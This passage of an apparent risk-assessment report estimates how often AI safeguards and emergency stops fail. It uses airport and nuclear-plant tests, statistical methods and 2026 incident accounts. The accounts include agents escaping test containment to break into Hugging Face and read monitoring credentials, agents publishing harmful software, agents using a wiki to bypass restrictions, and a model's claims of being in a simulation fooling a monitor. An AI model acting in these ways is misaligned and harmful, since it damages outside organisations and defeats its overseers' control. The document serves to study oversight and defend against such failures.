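The TSA objected, in a statement reprinted in Techdirt's *TSA*, that the tests examined "only a discrete segment" of its defences. Roth called the tests an accurate reflection of aviation security as a whole. That seems too strong, because air marshals and reinforced cockpit doors operate only after the checkpoint. The 96% is the failure rate of one layer, and an attack on an aircraft also has to get past the others.

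The choice of testers affects the result even when the test stays the same. In fiscal year 2015, local TSA staff ran 5,213 covert checkpoint tests at 170 airports, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* of 2017. A contractor repeated the standard tests at 40 airports, and screeners generally did worse than they had with the local testers. One likely reason, described in GAO's *Aviation Security* of 2016, is that airports struggled to find testers screeners would not recognise.

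The TSA then had headquarters staff and airport staff run the same test scenarios. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) found that headquarters testers got more items past the checkpoints than airport testers did in each of three successive six-month periods. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said staff recognised the test bag because it was always the same one. An AI company's monitoring staff could likewise learn to recognise the accounts their colleagues use for tests.

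### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

Guards at American nuclear plants do far better against mock attackers. The NRC tests each plant with mock attacks every three years, normally in two exercises. Inspectors study the site's defences and design scenarios to exploit possible weaknesses, with advice from military special forces. A mock adversary force then tries to reach a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or drain the spent fuel pool. A target set is equivalent to a minimal cut set in a fault tree.

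The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives the scoring rules and the results for 2025, which include one fuel facility.

| Score | Rule | Exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out the approved defence plan effectively | 30 |
| Marginal | The guards saved part of the target set, but the attackers reached some of it first | 1 |
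| Ineffective | The guards did not carry out the plan effectively | 2 |
| Indeterminate | An anomaly, such as poor control of the exercise, obscured the outcome | 0 |

The guards were effective in 91% of the exercises and ineffective in 6% (95% interval 0.7% to 20%). Counting the one marginal exercise as a failure raises the failure rate to 9% (2% to 24%). The scores are based on the defence plan, so an ineffective rating does not necessarily mean that the attackers destroyed a whole target set.

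Eight exercises from 2018 to 2025 were ineffective, which would be about 3% if every year had as many exercises as 2025. Nuclear News' *NRC publishes report to Congress on security findings* (2024) lists 18 inspections for 2023, the same number as in 2025, but the other years may have differed.

These exercises are easier for the defenders than the airport tests. The NRC limits the attackers to a "design-basis threat", a fixed set of attacker numbers, equipment and tactics that plants must be able to withstand. The guards also know that an exercise is under way, because a separate force protects the real plant during it. The exercises therefore measure how well alert guards respond to an attack of a specified strength. Like announced stop drills, they provide little evidence about whether anyone would notice a problem on an ordinary night.

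After 2028 the NRC plans to stop running the exercises and instead observe a single one that each plant runs itself. The airport results are a reason to worry about this, although the NRC's presence should limit how much easier a plant can make the test.

### The routine record beside the test

The same safeguards look much better in their routine records. The airport scores in the table come from GAO's 2016 report. The covert tests of guards at federal buildings come from GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025). The guards' routine record comes from a Homeland Security official's memo, quoted in Government Executive's *Oversight of contract security guards at federal buildings is lacking, OIG says* (2024).

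| Safeguard | Routine record | Against testers |
|---|---|---|
| Airport screeners | Scores for following procedures and dealing with passengers generally above 80%, 2009–2014 | Missed 67 of 70 items |
| Guards at federal buildings | Inspectors found problems on under 1% of visits to guard posts | Missed 13 of 27 items |
| Nuclear plant security | No finding above the lowest of four colour ratings in 162 inspections | 3 of 33 exercises marginal or ineffective |

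The agency that oversees the building guards also ran nearly 500 covert tests of its own, and the guards missed about half of the items. Tests by insiders can therefore produce results similar to those of tests by outsiders.

Routine checks are necessary, but they mostly show whether people follow procedures and equipment works. A guard can stand at the right post with the right paperwork and still miss a knife. At nuclear plants in 2025, 18 mock-attack inspections produced five findings, while 241 inspections under the other procedures, excluding cybersecurity, produced 15.

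Readers who look only at the ratings can also miss a failed test. All eight ineffective exercises led to findings rated Green, which means "very low" security significance.

### Estimating the weaknesses that nobody has found

Suppose a red team makes 200 attempts, and 20 succeed. Sorting the successes by the weakness behind them gives one weakness that appeared 11 times, two that appeared twice each, and five that appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives the probability that the next attempt will reveal a new weakness:

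(weaknesses seen exactly once)/(attempts) = 5/200 = 2.5%

This works because an attempt moved to the end of the series would reveal something new only if no other attempt had revealed the same weakness, which is true of five of the 200. If an attempt reveals weakness *j* with probability *p*ⱼ, the expected number of weaknesses seen exactly once in *n* attempts is *n* Σ *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)^(*n*−1). Dividing by *n* gives the expected chance that an attempt following *n* − 1 others reveals something new.

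A standard approximation puts the margin of error at about 3 percentage points, so the true chance could be anywhere from almost zero to 5%. A related formula estimates that further attempts will reveal 5*t* − 2*t*² new weaknesses, where *t* is the ratio of new attempts to old ones. This leaves out later terms, which are tiny here. Another 100 attempts should therefore reveal about two new weaknesses.

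The estimate is also a starting point for judging repairs. The testers succeed in 10% of attempts, of which 7.5 points come from known weaknesses and 2.5 from weaknesses that nobody has found yet. If the company fixes all eight known weaknesses perfectly, the same kind of attempt should still succeed about 2.5% of the time. If the repairs remove only 80% of the known risk, the success rate is 4%.

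Good–Turing assumes that every attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution. Attackers who adapt violate this assumption, which can make the estimate too low or too high. If a team finds a weakness on its tenth attempt and exploits it successfully in the remaining 190, no weakness has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero even though the team stopped looking for others after the tenth attempt. If a team moves on after each discovery, every weakness appears exactly once, however easy it would be to find again, and the estimate is too high. One discovery may also suggest where to look for the next. After a repair, attackers who had relied on the old weakness will look elsewhere, so 2.5% is probably too low for them.

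Using separate teams that don't communicate helps, because the company can treat each team as a single observation and record which weaknesses it found. What a team learns during testing then doesn't invalidate the calculation, though 20 teams provide only 20 observations.

### Bounding the largest unseen weakness

A 2.5% chance of finding a new weakness could come from one fairly easy weakness or from a thousand obscure ones. The difference matters because an attacker can use an easy weakness repeatedly. In *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) derive upper bounds on the probability of the most common category (here, a weakness) that has not yet appeared. Their model records whether each category appears in each observation, which suits a record of what separate teams or attempts found.

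If the number of possible categories *M* is known, a simple bound extends the rule of three:

ln(*M*/α)/*n*

Here α is the accepted chance of error. With a list of 50 possible weaknesses, 200 attempts and 95% confidence, the bound is ln(1,000)/200, or 3.5%. For a single weakness chosen in advance, it would be 1.5%, which is lower because the claim doesn't have to hold for all 50 at once. Colombi and colleagues also develop bounds that use the pattern of the results, but they show that no valid method can generally give a bound of smaller order than ln(*K*/α)/*n*, where *K* is the number of categories still unseen. With 42 of the 50 unseen, that is 3.4%, so a more sophisticated method would improve the bound little here.

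The red team can also use this formula to decide when to stop testing. They would need about 690 attempts to show with 95% confidence that no unseen weakness on the list has more than a 1% chance of turning up in an attempt.

But nobody has a complete list of the ways to defeat an AI safeguard. Colombi and colleagues prove that when the number of categories (here, weaknesses) has no limit, no useful bound can depend on the number of attempts alone. If a safeguard had a million weaknesses, each with a 5% chance of turning up in an attempt, about 35 would still be unseen after 200 attempts. But each attempt would have revealed about 50,000 weaknesses, so testers would know from the results that the case was extreme. A bound that uses the results can therefore still work, provided the expected number of weaknesses revealed per attempt is finite.

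Like Good–Turing, these bounds require independent observations with constant probabilities, so they do not cover a more capable attacker.

### What a discovered flaw does to the estimate

In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that two outside researchers, given three weeks of deep access to OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, had found gaps in it. A finding like this should raise the estimated probability of failure against an opponent but should not change the estimate for random faults.

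In the invented fault tree, missed detection has a probability of 5% and the whole chain has a PFD of 17%. If testers defeat the monitor in six of 20 attempts, an assessor can replace the 5% with 30% for opponents of similar skill and access, which raises the total to 39%. The interval around the 30% estimate, 12% to 54%, gives totals from 23% to 60%. These totals could be too high for outside attackers, who may know less than testers with deep access, and too low for an AI system that already works inside the company and can make many more attempts.

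The finding is also evidence about weaknesses that the testers missed. Suppose that, before the test, an assessor sees a 50% chance that the safeguard has no weaknesses, a 25% chance that it has one, a 12.5% chance that it has two, and so on, for an average of one. Suppose also that the testers have a 50% chance of finding each weakness, and that the company repairs every one they find.

| Weaknesses found and repaired | Expected number remaining | Chance that none remain |
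|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 56% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 42% |
| 3 | 1.33 | 32% |
| 5 | 2.00 | 18% |

Three perfect repairs make the safeguard better than it was. But unless the testers are thorough, the assessor should expect more remaining weaknesses than before the test, because the test has shown that the original estimate was too optimistic. If the testers find each weakness with probability *d*, the expected number remaining after *k* repairs is (1 − *d*)(*k* + 1)/(1 + *d*). With *d* = 90%, the expected number remaining after three repairs is only 0.2.

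Two teams working separately can provide a rough estimate of *d*. Suppose one team finds six weaknesses and the other finds five, with three in common. The first team found three of the second team's five, so its *d* is about 60%. If its six weaknesses are about 60% of the total, that suggests a total of ten. The teams found eight between them, which leaves about two that neither found. Both teams probably find the easy weaknesses first, which makes the estimate of *d* too high and the estimate of the number remaining too low.

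### How far a repair restores confidence

A flaw that testers have reported still counts fully against the safeguard until somebody fixes it. After 2015, TSA inspectors submitted nine vulnerabilities to a new process for resolving them, and by September 2018 the process had formally resolved none, according to GAO's 2019 report. In some cases, choosing an office to start the work took up to seven months. GAO told Congress that the Department of Homeland Security later added deadlines.

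Even a large repair effort may achieve little. After the 2015 tests, the TSA changed its procedures and gave about 98% of its screeners a new eight-hour course. The Inspector General's next round of tests covered 20 airports and again found failures by people, equipment and procedures, according to the *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019). A source quoted in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) said that a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark". If the two rounds were comparable, the repairs removed about a sixth of the failures. The second figure is vague and the tests may have differed, but these results give little reason to assume that a completed repair works.

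People who know what changed should test the repair by trying to get past it. If 30 such attempts on the repaired monitor all fail, the 95% upper bound on their success rate is 9.5%, and the total for the invented chain falls from 39% to at most 21%. Repeating the original attempts would be much weaker evidence, because a narrow repair can block only those attempts. The testers should also retest the other parts of the safeguard, since the repair may have changed them.

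When a company uses the repaired monitor on a more capable model, it has to repeat the 30 attempts with testers, human or AI, at least as capable as that model.

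## Failures and emergency stops at AI developers

In 2026, AI developers began to publish accounts of real demands on their safeguards, meaning cases in which an agent acted outside its limits and someone had to notice and stop it. These accounts often show which step in detecting or stopping the agent failed, how long the stop took and how the company found out. They are much less useful for estimating a probability of failure on demand (PFD), because companies rarely publish the number of demands.

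### A pause during internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's earlier tests had not covered, such as posting results on a public website when it had been told to post them only internally. OpenAI paused access. Monitoring and the decision to stop both worked, but OpenAI gave no times, so the case doesn't show how fast either was.

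Before restoring access, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed "a small set" of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity.

This evidence is stronger when the set is larger. If five independent replays produce no serious miss, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious misses is 45%. The bound falls to 14% with 20 such replays and 3% with 100. OpenAI also notes that a replayed model may not repeat the original action. A replay in which the model behaves well doesn't test the monitor, so it should not count as a success.

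The severity ratings are debatable too. In one miss rated low-severity, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that part of the system, but the command timed out before it ran. A reviewer who rated misses by the harm they could have caused might have rated this one serious.

When the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether the pause was a false alarm and the work can continue. The user probably wants the work finished, so OpenAI would need to test these decisions separately from the monitor.

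OpenAI also reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it began restoring access. That report covers only what the company noticed. On the day it published the post, OpenAI was discovering that agents in a testing environment had broken into another company's systems the week before.

### The Hugging Face incident

That company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives a detailed timeline with several earlier chances to intervene.

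In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents taking the test. The on-call staff said there was no need to stop the test. The tool had detected the problem, but the decision not to stop the test was wrong, at least in hindsight.

On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked a shared service offline, responders took the service down and revoked the agents' credentials. The tests resumed on 7 July, before OpenAI understood the problem, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

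The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July at 12:03 UTC. According to the timeline, agents read 956 stored secrets at 14:43, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. A stop within two and a half hours of the alert would have prevented agents from reading the secrets. A slow stop can therefore also expose the safeguards to attack.

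Stopping the tests did not remove everything the agents had left behind. An administrator account that an agent had created at 16:48 lasted until 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after the stop began. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything using that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found another version from the same family still running and shut it down.

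### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six of those runs, in which a model gained access to real organisations' systems. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

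Containment failed, and at first nobody noticed. Neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the tests knew about the misconfiguration, and the first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected anything. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not begin its review until 23 July. It then stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and identified the incidents the next day.

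The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so checking the logs every few hours might have caught them in progress. But even an hour's delay would have been too long in one incident, in which a model published harmful software on a public repository. By the time the repository's own security systems removed it, about an hour later, 15 real systems had run it.

The review had also missed some transcripts, which Anthropic discovered in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

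### What a test in hindsight can show

Both companies checked whether their newer safeguards would have caught these incidents. OpenAI wrote that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. The page would have come about nine days before the alert that led to the stop.

Tests like this are better at revealing weaknesses than at ruling them out. Anthropic found that its new monitors for reviewing transcripts afterwards would have missed the incident with the harmful software, because they treated as true the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. A safeguard that blocks dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code would have stopped two of the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. The one miss shows that the safeguard can fail on a real incident,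 but a result of two out of three is compatible with a miss rate anywhere from 0.8% to 91%.

A monitor's success at detecting a past incident is harder to interpret than a failure because the engineers already know what the monitor has to find. OpenAI used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitor better at finding this kind of behaviour in old records, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). If the current monitor includes those improvements, its success mainly shows that they work on the incident they were based on.

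Replaying one incident also doesn't measure how often a monitor raises false alarms. A monitor that flagged every run would have caught the Hugging Face agents. If a company had a million harmless runs a week and its monitor flagged one in 1,000 of them, staff would receive 1,000 false alarms a week and could easily miss a real alarm. OpenAI could show how often its monitor raises alerts by running it on all its records from May to July and publishing the number.

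The correct alert on 27 June did not lead to a stop, so another might not have either. The claim is therefore only about detection.

A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's designers had not used to improve it. Anthropic has published the transcript of the harmful-software incident, so other developers could run their monitors on it without adjusting them first. Such evidence would build up slowly. A monitor that caught all four unfamiliar incidents it was tested on could still have a miss rate of up to 53%, at 95% confidence.

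### The stop that took two and a half hours

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training environment. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the times from the company's incident report. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first successfully contacted an outside chatbot, and a staff member acknowledged the alert three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

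The problem was detected quickly, and someone knew about the alert within 15 minutes. But the automatic stop failed, and the people who should have stepped in were slow to act. By contrast, when the automatic trip failed at the Salem reactor, an operator shut the reactor down manually within 25 seconds.

OpenAI had stated in its August report on the Hugging Face incident that staff who receive a page are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If this rule applied to this alert, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours. The published times don't show whether they took too long to decide, did not realise that the automatic stop had failed, or had trouble ending the run.

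The automatic stop failed on its only known demand, which gives a 95% interval of 2.5% to 100% for its probability of failure on demand (PFD). This is evidence against a PFD as low as 1 in 100, unless the stop had worked many times before in unpublished cases.

### What the 35 seconds measure

OpenAI announced Control Room and its 35-second limit in November. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) connects the system to an alert that had failed to trigger the expected stop.

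Accounts differ on when the 35 seconds begin. OpenAI counts from "a decision to intervene", while 凤凰网 reports that the count starts when Control Room receives the order. If somebody needs five minutes to find the right job and enter the order, only OpenAI's count includes those minutes. Olivier describes the 35 seconds as a goal, while the other two present it as what the system already does.

The table compares the 35 seconds with the times from the two OpenAI incidents. For Hugging Face, the count starts when the agents regained internet access on 8 July.

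| Part of the stop chain | Hugging Face, July | Training run, September | Control Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access to alert | 11.5 days | About 12 minutes | Not included |
| Alert to first stop | 5 hours 34 minutes | About 2 hours 30 minutes | Only the last part, up to 35 seconds |
| First stop to last known copy | About 10 days | Not published | Not included |

If staff had decided to stop the September run as soon as they acknowledged the alert, Control Room could have ended the run's output within 16 minutes of the first contact. If they did not decide until two hours and 25 minutes had passed, Control Room would have saved a few minutes at most.

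OpenAI's targets lead to a similar conclusion. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Stopping the activity through Control Room takes another 35 seconds, which is 1% of the total of just over an hour. The harmful software in Anthropic's incident was online for about an hour. In the invented fault tree, too, a perfect stop command barely lowered its total.

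Control Room could help much more if the monitor triggered the stop automatically. 凤凰网 reports that the monitors can do this for sufficiently serious risks, by sending the job's identification number to Control Room. In September, an automatic stop would have come less than 13 minutes after the first contact. But it relies on the connection between the alert and the stop, which failed in September. OpenAI would therefore need to test the two together, starting from a simulated dangerous action instead of a typed command. Every false alarm at that level of risk would also stop a job unnecessarily.

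The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from stored copies of jobs' permissions. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate, but that would save less time than deciding slightly sooner to stop the job. Coverage matters more than this delay, because Control Room's PFD is 1 for any job that is not yet connected. According to 凤凰网, Control Room covered all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs in November, and the company was still adding others.

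Halting a model's output does not stop programs the model has already started elsewhere. In July, agents put such a program on Hugging Face's servers. Stopping the agents would have cut off new instructions to the program, but someone still had to find and remove it.

### Rates when the number of runs is known

Unusually, Anthropic's reviews report both the number of failures and the number of cases searched. The intervals below assume that failures are rare and independent, so their number follows a Poisson distribution.

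| What is counted | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 runs in 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 | 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 10,800 |
| 3 incidents in 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,100 |
| 7 runs in 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million | 1 in 171 million to 1 in 33 million |

Four of the six runs in the first row were attempts at the same test and attacked the same organisation. They were not independent, so the second row is a fairer guide to the uncertainty. The interval in that row is probably still too narrow, because a single outside company built the tests in all the incidents, and a fault in how it worked with Anthropic could have affected many runs at once.

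The last row, from Anthropic's second search, has a rate almost 3,000 times lower than the first, although it includes one more failure. That search covered many transcripts from ordinary training and other work with little connection to cybersecurity tests. Its rate would be a poor forecast for the next cybersecurity test, as the first row's rate would be for ordinary training.

Anthropic has not published the number of runs that the misconfiguration connected to the internet, and neither total is that number. If 600 of the 141,006 runs were connected, one in 100 of those led to a break-in. A company would need this rate to judge how dangerous the next misconfiguration would be.

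An experiment avoids this problem because the tester chooses the number of attempts. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Anthropic's test of its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitoring caught eight attacks in every trial, 12 in some trials and 20 in none. Anthropic's figure of 50% caught therefore counts every attack that the monitoring caught at least once. Since it caught each of the 12 between one and nine times, the average detection rate in a single trial was between 23% and 47%. A real attack may get only one review, which makes this range more relevant than the 50%.

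### Counts without a denominator

OpenAI's accounts of three alerts in 2026 (27 June, 19 July and 20 September) make clear whether a stop followed within 30 minutes. None of the three led to a stop in that time. If they were the only demands, the 95% interval for the probability of failure on demand (PFD) with a 30-minute limit would be 29% to 100%.

The three published stops are very unlikely to be the only ones. Companies write long reports about stops that went wrong, while a job that somebody stops after five minutes probably gets only a line in an internal log. If OpenAI also made 57 prompt stops that it never published, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) would be 3 in 60, or 5%. The record of blowout preventers in 11 emergencies had the same weakness.

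Published failures give some information about the yearly failure rate of stops, which is the number of demands per year multiplied by the PFD. Three failures in a year fit an underlying rate of roughly 0.6 to 9 a year. But one would expect three failures from three demands with a PFD of 1, from 30 demands with a PFD of 1 in 10, or from 300 with a PFD of 1 in 100. Readers therefore can't tell from the count whether a mechanism is terrible but rarely needed, or fairly good but needed almost every day. To make that clear, a company would have to publish the number of genuine alerts, including the ones it handled well.

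An estimate would also have to define what counts as a demand. Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) mentions that a model Meta was developing hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company's misconfiguration. That was a containment failure like Anthropic's. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a different kind of incident in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, but the testers had deliberately given it access. OpenAI describes two unsanctioned actions by its GPT-5.6 Sol model in the institute's tests. Cases with deliberate access count as occasions when somebody should have intervened, but not as containment failures.

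Planned pauses should also be counted separately from emergency stops. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. This is relevant to the decision link because it shows that the company was willing to accept an interruption. But managers who can take days to arrange a pause have no time limit, so counting it as a successful emergency stop would make the estimated probability of failure on demand (PFD) too low.

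### Failures that nobody noticed

Until late July 2026, Anthropic could truthfully have said it knew of no such incidents, although all four had already happened. Having no known incidents is evidence of good containment only if the company would probably have noticed a failure.

Anthropic's first review found three of the four incidents now known. The wider search found all four, but this is weak evidence that it would find others. If the four were a random sample of all such incidents, the 95% lower bound on the share that the search can find would be 47%, so there could be about as many undiscovered incidents as known ones. The four are probably not a random sample, because the three that the first review found may be easier to find than most. The search could also miss incidents because Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts and might accept a model's false claim to be in a simulation,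 as Anthropic's monitor did.

Recent incident counts are too low because some incidents take time to come to light. Anthropic's January incident took about seven months. In another case, OpenAI agents used a German wiki to exchange messages. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that researchers traced the activity, which was under way by 19 June, and that OpenAI later acknowledged it. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that the company kept the incident quiet while it dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack.

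Insurers face a similar problem with accidents that nobody has claimed for yet, and they scale up recent counts based on past reporting delays. If a third of incidents become public within three months, two known incidents from the past three months would suggest a true total of about six. AI developers have published too few dates to estimate that fraction well, but the incident counts for autumn 2026 will probably rise.

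Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it kept searching, and a developer that had never searched its records could report no incidents. Better monitoring can also raise the number of reported incidents while the true number falls. To compare developers, regulators would need to know how many runs each one searched, how it searched, and what share of deliberately planted incidents the search found.

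## Expert judgement and combining the evidence into one estimate

A company that has run drills, hired a red team and searched its incident records will still lack some of the numbers it needs. It may know how often its stop command works in tests but have no data on the chance that a copy of the AI survives on another company's servers during a real emergency, so someone has to estimate that chance. The engineer who knows the system best can give a quick estimate, but a single answer gives no sign of how far to trust it. Structured elicitation collects estimates from several experts under fixed rules and combines them.

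### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke's Classical Model, which dates from the 1980s, gives more weight to experts who do well on questions whose answers the organiser already knows.

1. The organiser writes these "seed questions" about the experts' own field. For a stop mechanism, one might ask how many minutes the median manager took to order a stop in last year's drills.
2. For each question, every expert gives three numbers. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below the lowest, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the highest.
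3. The organiser counts how many true answers fall into each of the four ranges that these numbers create. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one answer below the lowest number, nine in each of the middle ranges and one above the highest number.
4. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by luck, stray at least this far from the expected pattern.
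5. An information score rewards narrow ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a chosen cutoff.
6. The experts then answer the questions that nobody can answer yet, and the organiser averages their probability distributions using the weights.

For *N* questions, let *s*ᵢ be the share of true answers in range *i* and *p*ᵢ the share that should be there. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2*N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ). The table shows this score for three invented experts who answer 20 questions each. In this example, each expert's misses fall equally above and below the expert's whole range, and the other true answers fall equally on either side of the expert's middle number.

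| Expert | True answers inside the expert's 90% ranges | Calibration score | Information score | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 of 20 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 80% |
| B | 14 of 20 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 20% |
| C | 10 of 20 | 0.0001 | 2.5 | Under 0.1% |

C gives the most precise answers and has almost no influence. In a simple average, C would have a third of the weight.

### Overconfidence and the gain from weighting

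Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, reviewed 33 applications of the method between 2006 and March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. At that rate, a panel of eight would contain fewer than three accurate experts on average. Choosing the most eminent people would not help much, because good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status, according to an article in *Resources*, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future.

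*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared ways of combining 530 experts' answers to 580 seed questions. The simplest was to average the experts' medians. Averaging their whole distributions with equal weights, and then taking the median, improved on this by 46%. Also weighting experts by performance raised the improvement to 65%. Most of the gain therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were, which a company can do without writing seed questions.

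Researchers still disagree about how much performance weights improve on equal weights. In an early comparison, Cooke's method beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that the comparison used the method's own scoring formula and the same questions that had set the weights. A fairer test sets the weights on some of the seed questions and scores the result on the rest. Across 62 studies tested this way, performance weights still outperformed equal weights, according to Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment*. However, *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites some evidence that equal weights do about as well or only slightly worse.

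Weighting can also give one or two experts nearly all the influence. In simulations with eight experts and 20 seed questions, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) found that optimised weights left an effective panel of 1.2 to 1.5 experts. This did little harm in the simulations as long as a well-informed, calibrated expert was among those who kept significant weight. A company with a small panel should probably report the result under both sets of weights and treat a large gap between them as part of the uncertainty.

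Single-number estimates are especially risky to average. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that their errors appear to be very fat-tailed, meaning that huge errors are fairly common, and that averages of such estimates may never converge as more are added. Suppose three experts put the probability of failure on demand (PFD) at 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Their average is 3.4%. Without the most pessimistic expert it would be about 1 in 2,000, so the average depends almost entirely on whether that expert is included. A geometric mean (here the cube root of the product) would give 1 in 1,000 and look less erratic. But if each expert is equally likely to be right, the probability that the next attempted stop fails is 3.4%.

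### How AI risk modellers elicit their inputs

The most detailed published procedure for AI comes from SaferAI, a non-profit. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues break a harmful scenario into steps and ask experts for the probability of each. They have applied the procedure in depth only to AI-assisted cyberattacks, but they believe it would also suit loss of control.

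The experts follow a protocol called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a confidence that the truth lies between those limits. Experts first make these estimates alone, then discuss them as a group and revise them. The organisers combine the revised estimates, giving each expert equal weight.

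The experts also say how their answer would change with the evidence. Murray and colleagues ask, for each of about five tasks of rising difficulty, how likely a step would be to succeed if that were the hardest task the AI model could do. A company could similarly ask how likely a stop mechanism's monitor is to catch a real incident in time if it catches 60%, 80% or 95% of planted ones. The company could then turn each new test result into an estimate without consulting the experts again.

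Murray and colleagues simulate the whole scenario by drawing one expert at a time and using that person's answers for every input. This prevents an optimist's answers from being mixed with a pessimist's and partly cancelling out.

To check that reviewers were paying attention, researchers secretly altered three of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, before sending all 12 to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three altered probabilities. This is encouraging, but the result is also compatible with a reviewer who spots only 37% of such errors, and it doesn't show whether the other nine probabilities were right.

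Experts can need up to a month of part-time work to assess a single scenario, so Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Its estimates closely followed those of one of two human groups. When they gave it two benchmarks that measure similar abilities, its answers differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. But consistent estimates can still be wrong, and the five simulated experts probably share the model's mistakes. Using several different models and testing them on seed questions might help. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to groups of language models and found that they gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though not the best result on every measure.

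The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, found no consensus on what that is. Their review, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, lists unanswered questions about how to structure a risk model, how much it should cover, how to use evidence in it, how to validate it and who should maintain it. It also notes that well-calibrated estimates are hard to get from experts, and that the classical methods assume people can list in advance the ways a system might fail. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that some safety practices at AI developers conflict with established risk management or may undermine it.

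A stop mechanism is easier to assess than "all the risks of an AI system" because the company can define failure exactly and stage a drill. The hardest problem is still that a panel can't give a probability for a failure that none of its members has thought of.

### Allowing for a faulty argument

There is a way to leave room for such failures. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* that a calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or someone may have made a mistake in the arithmetic. The full probability is:

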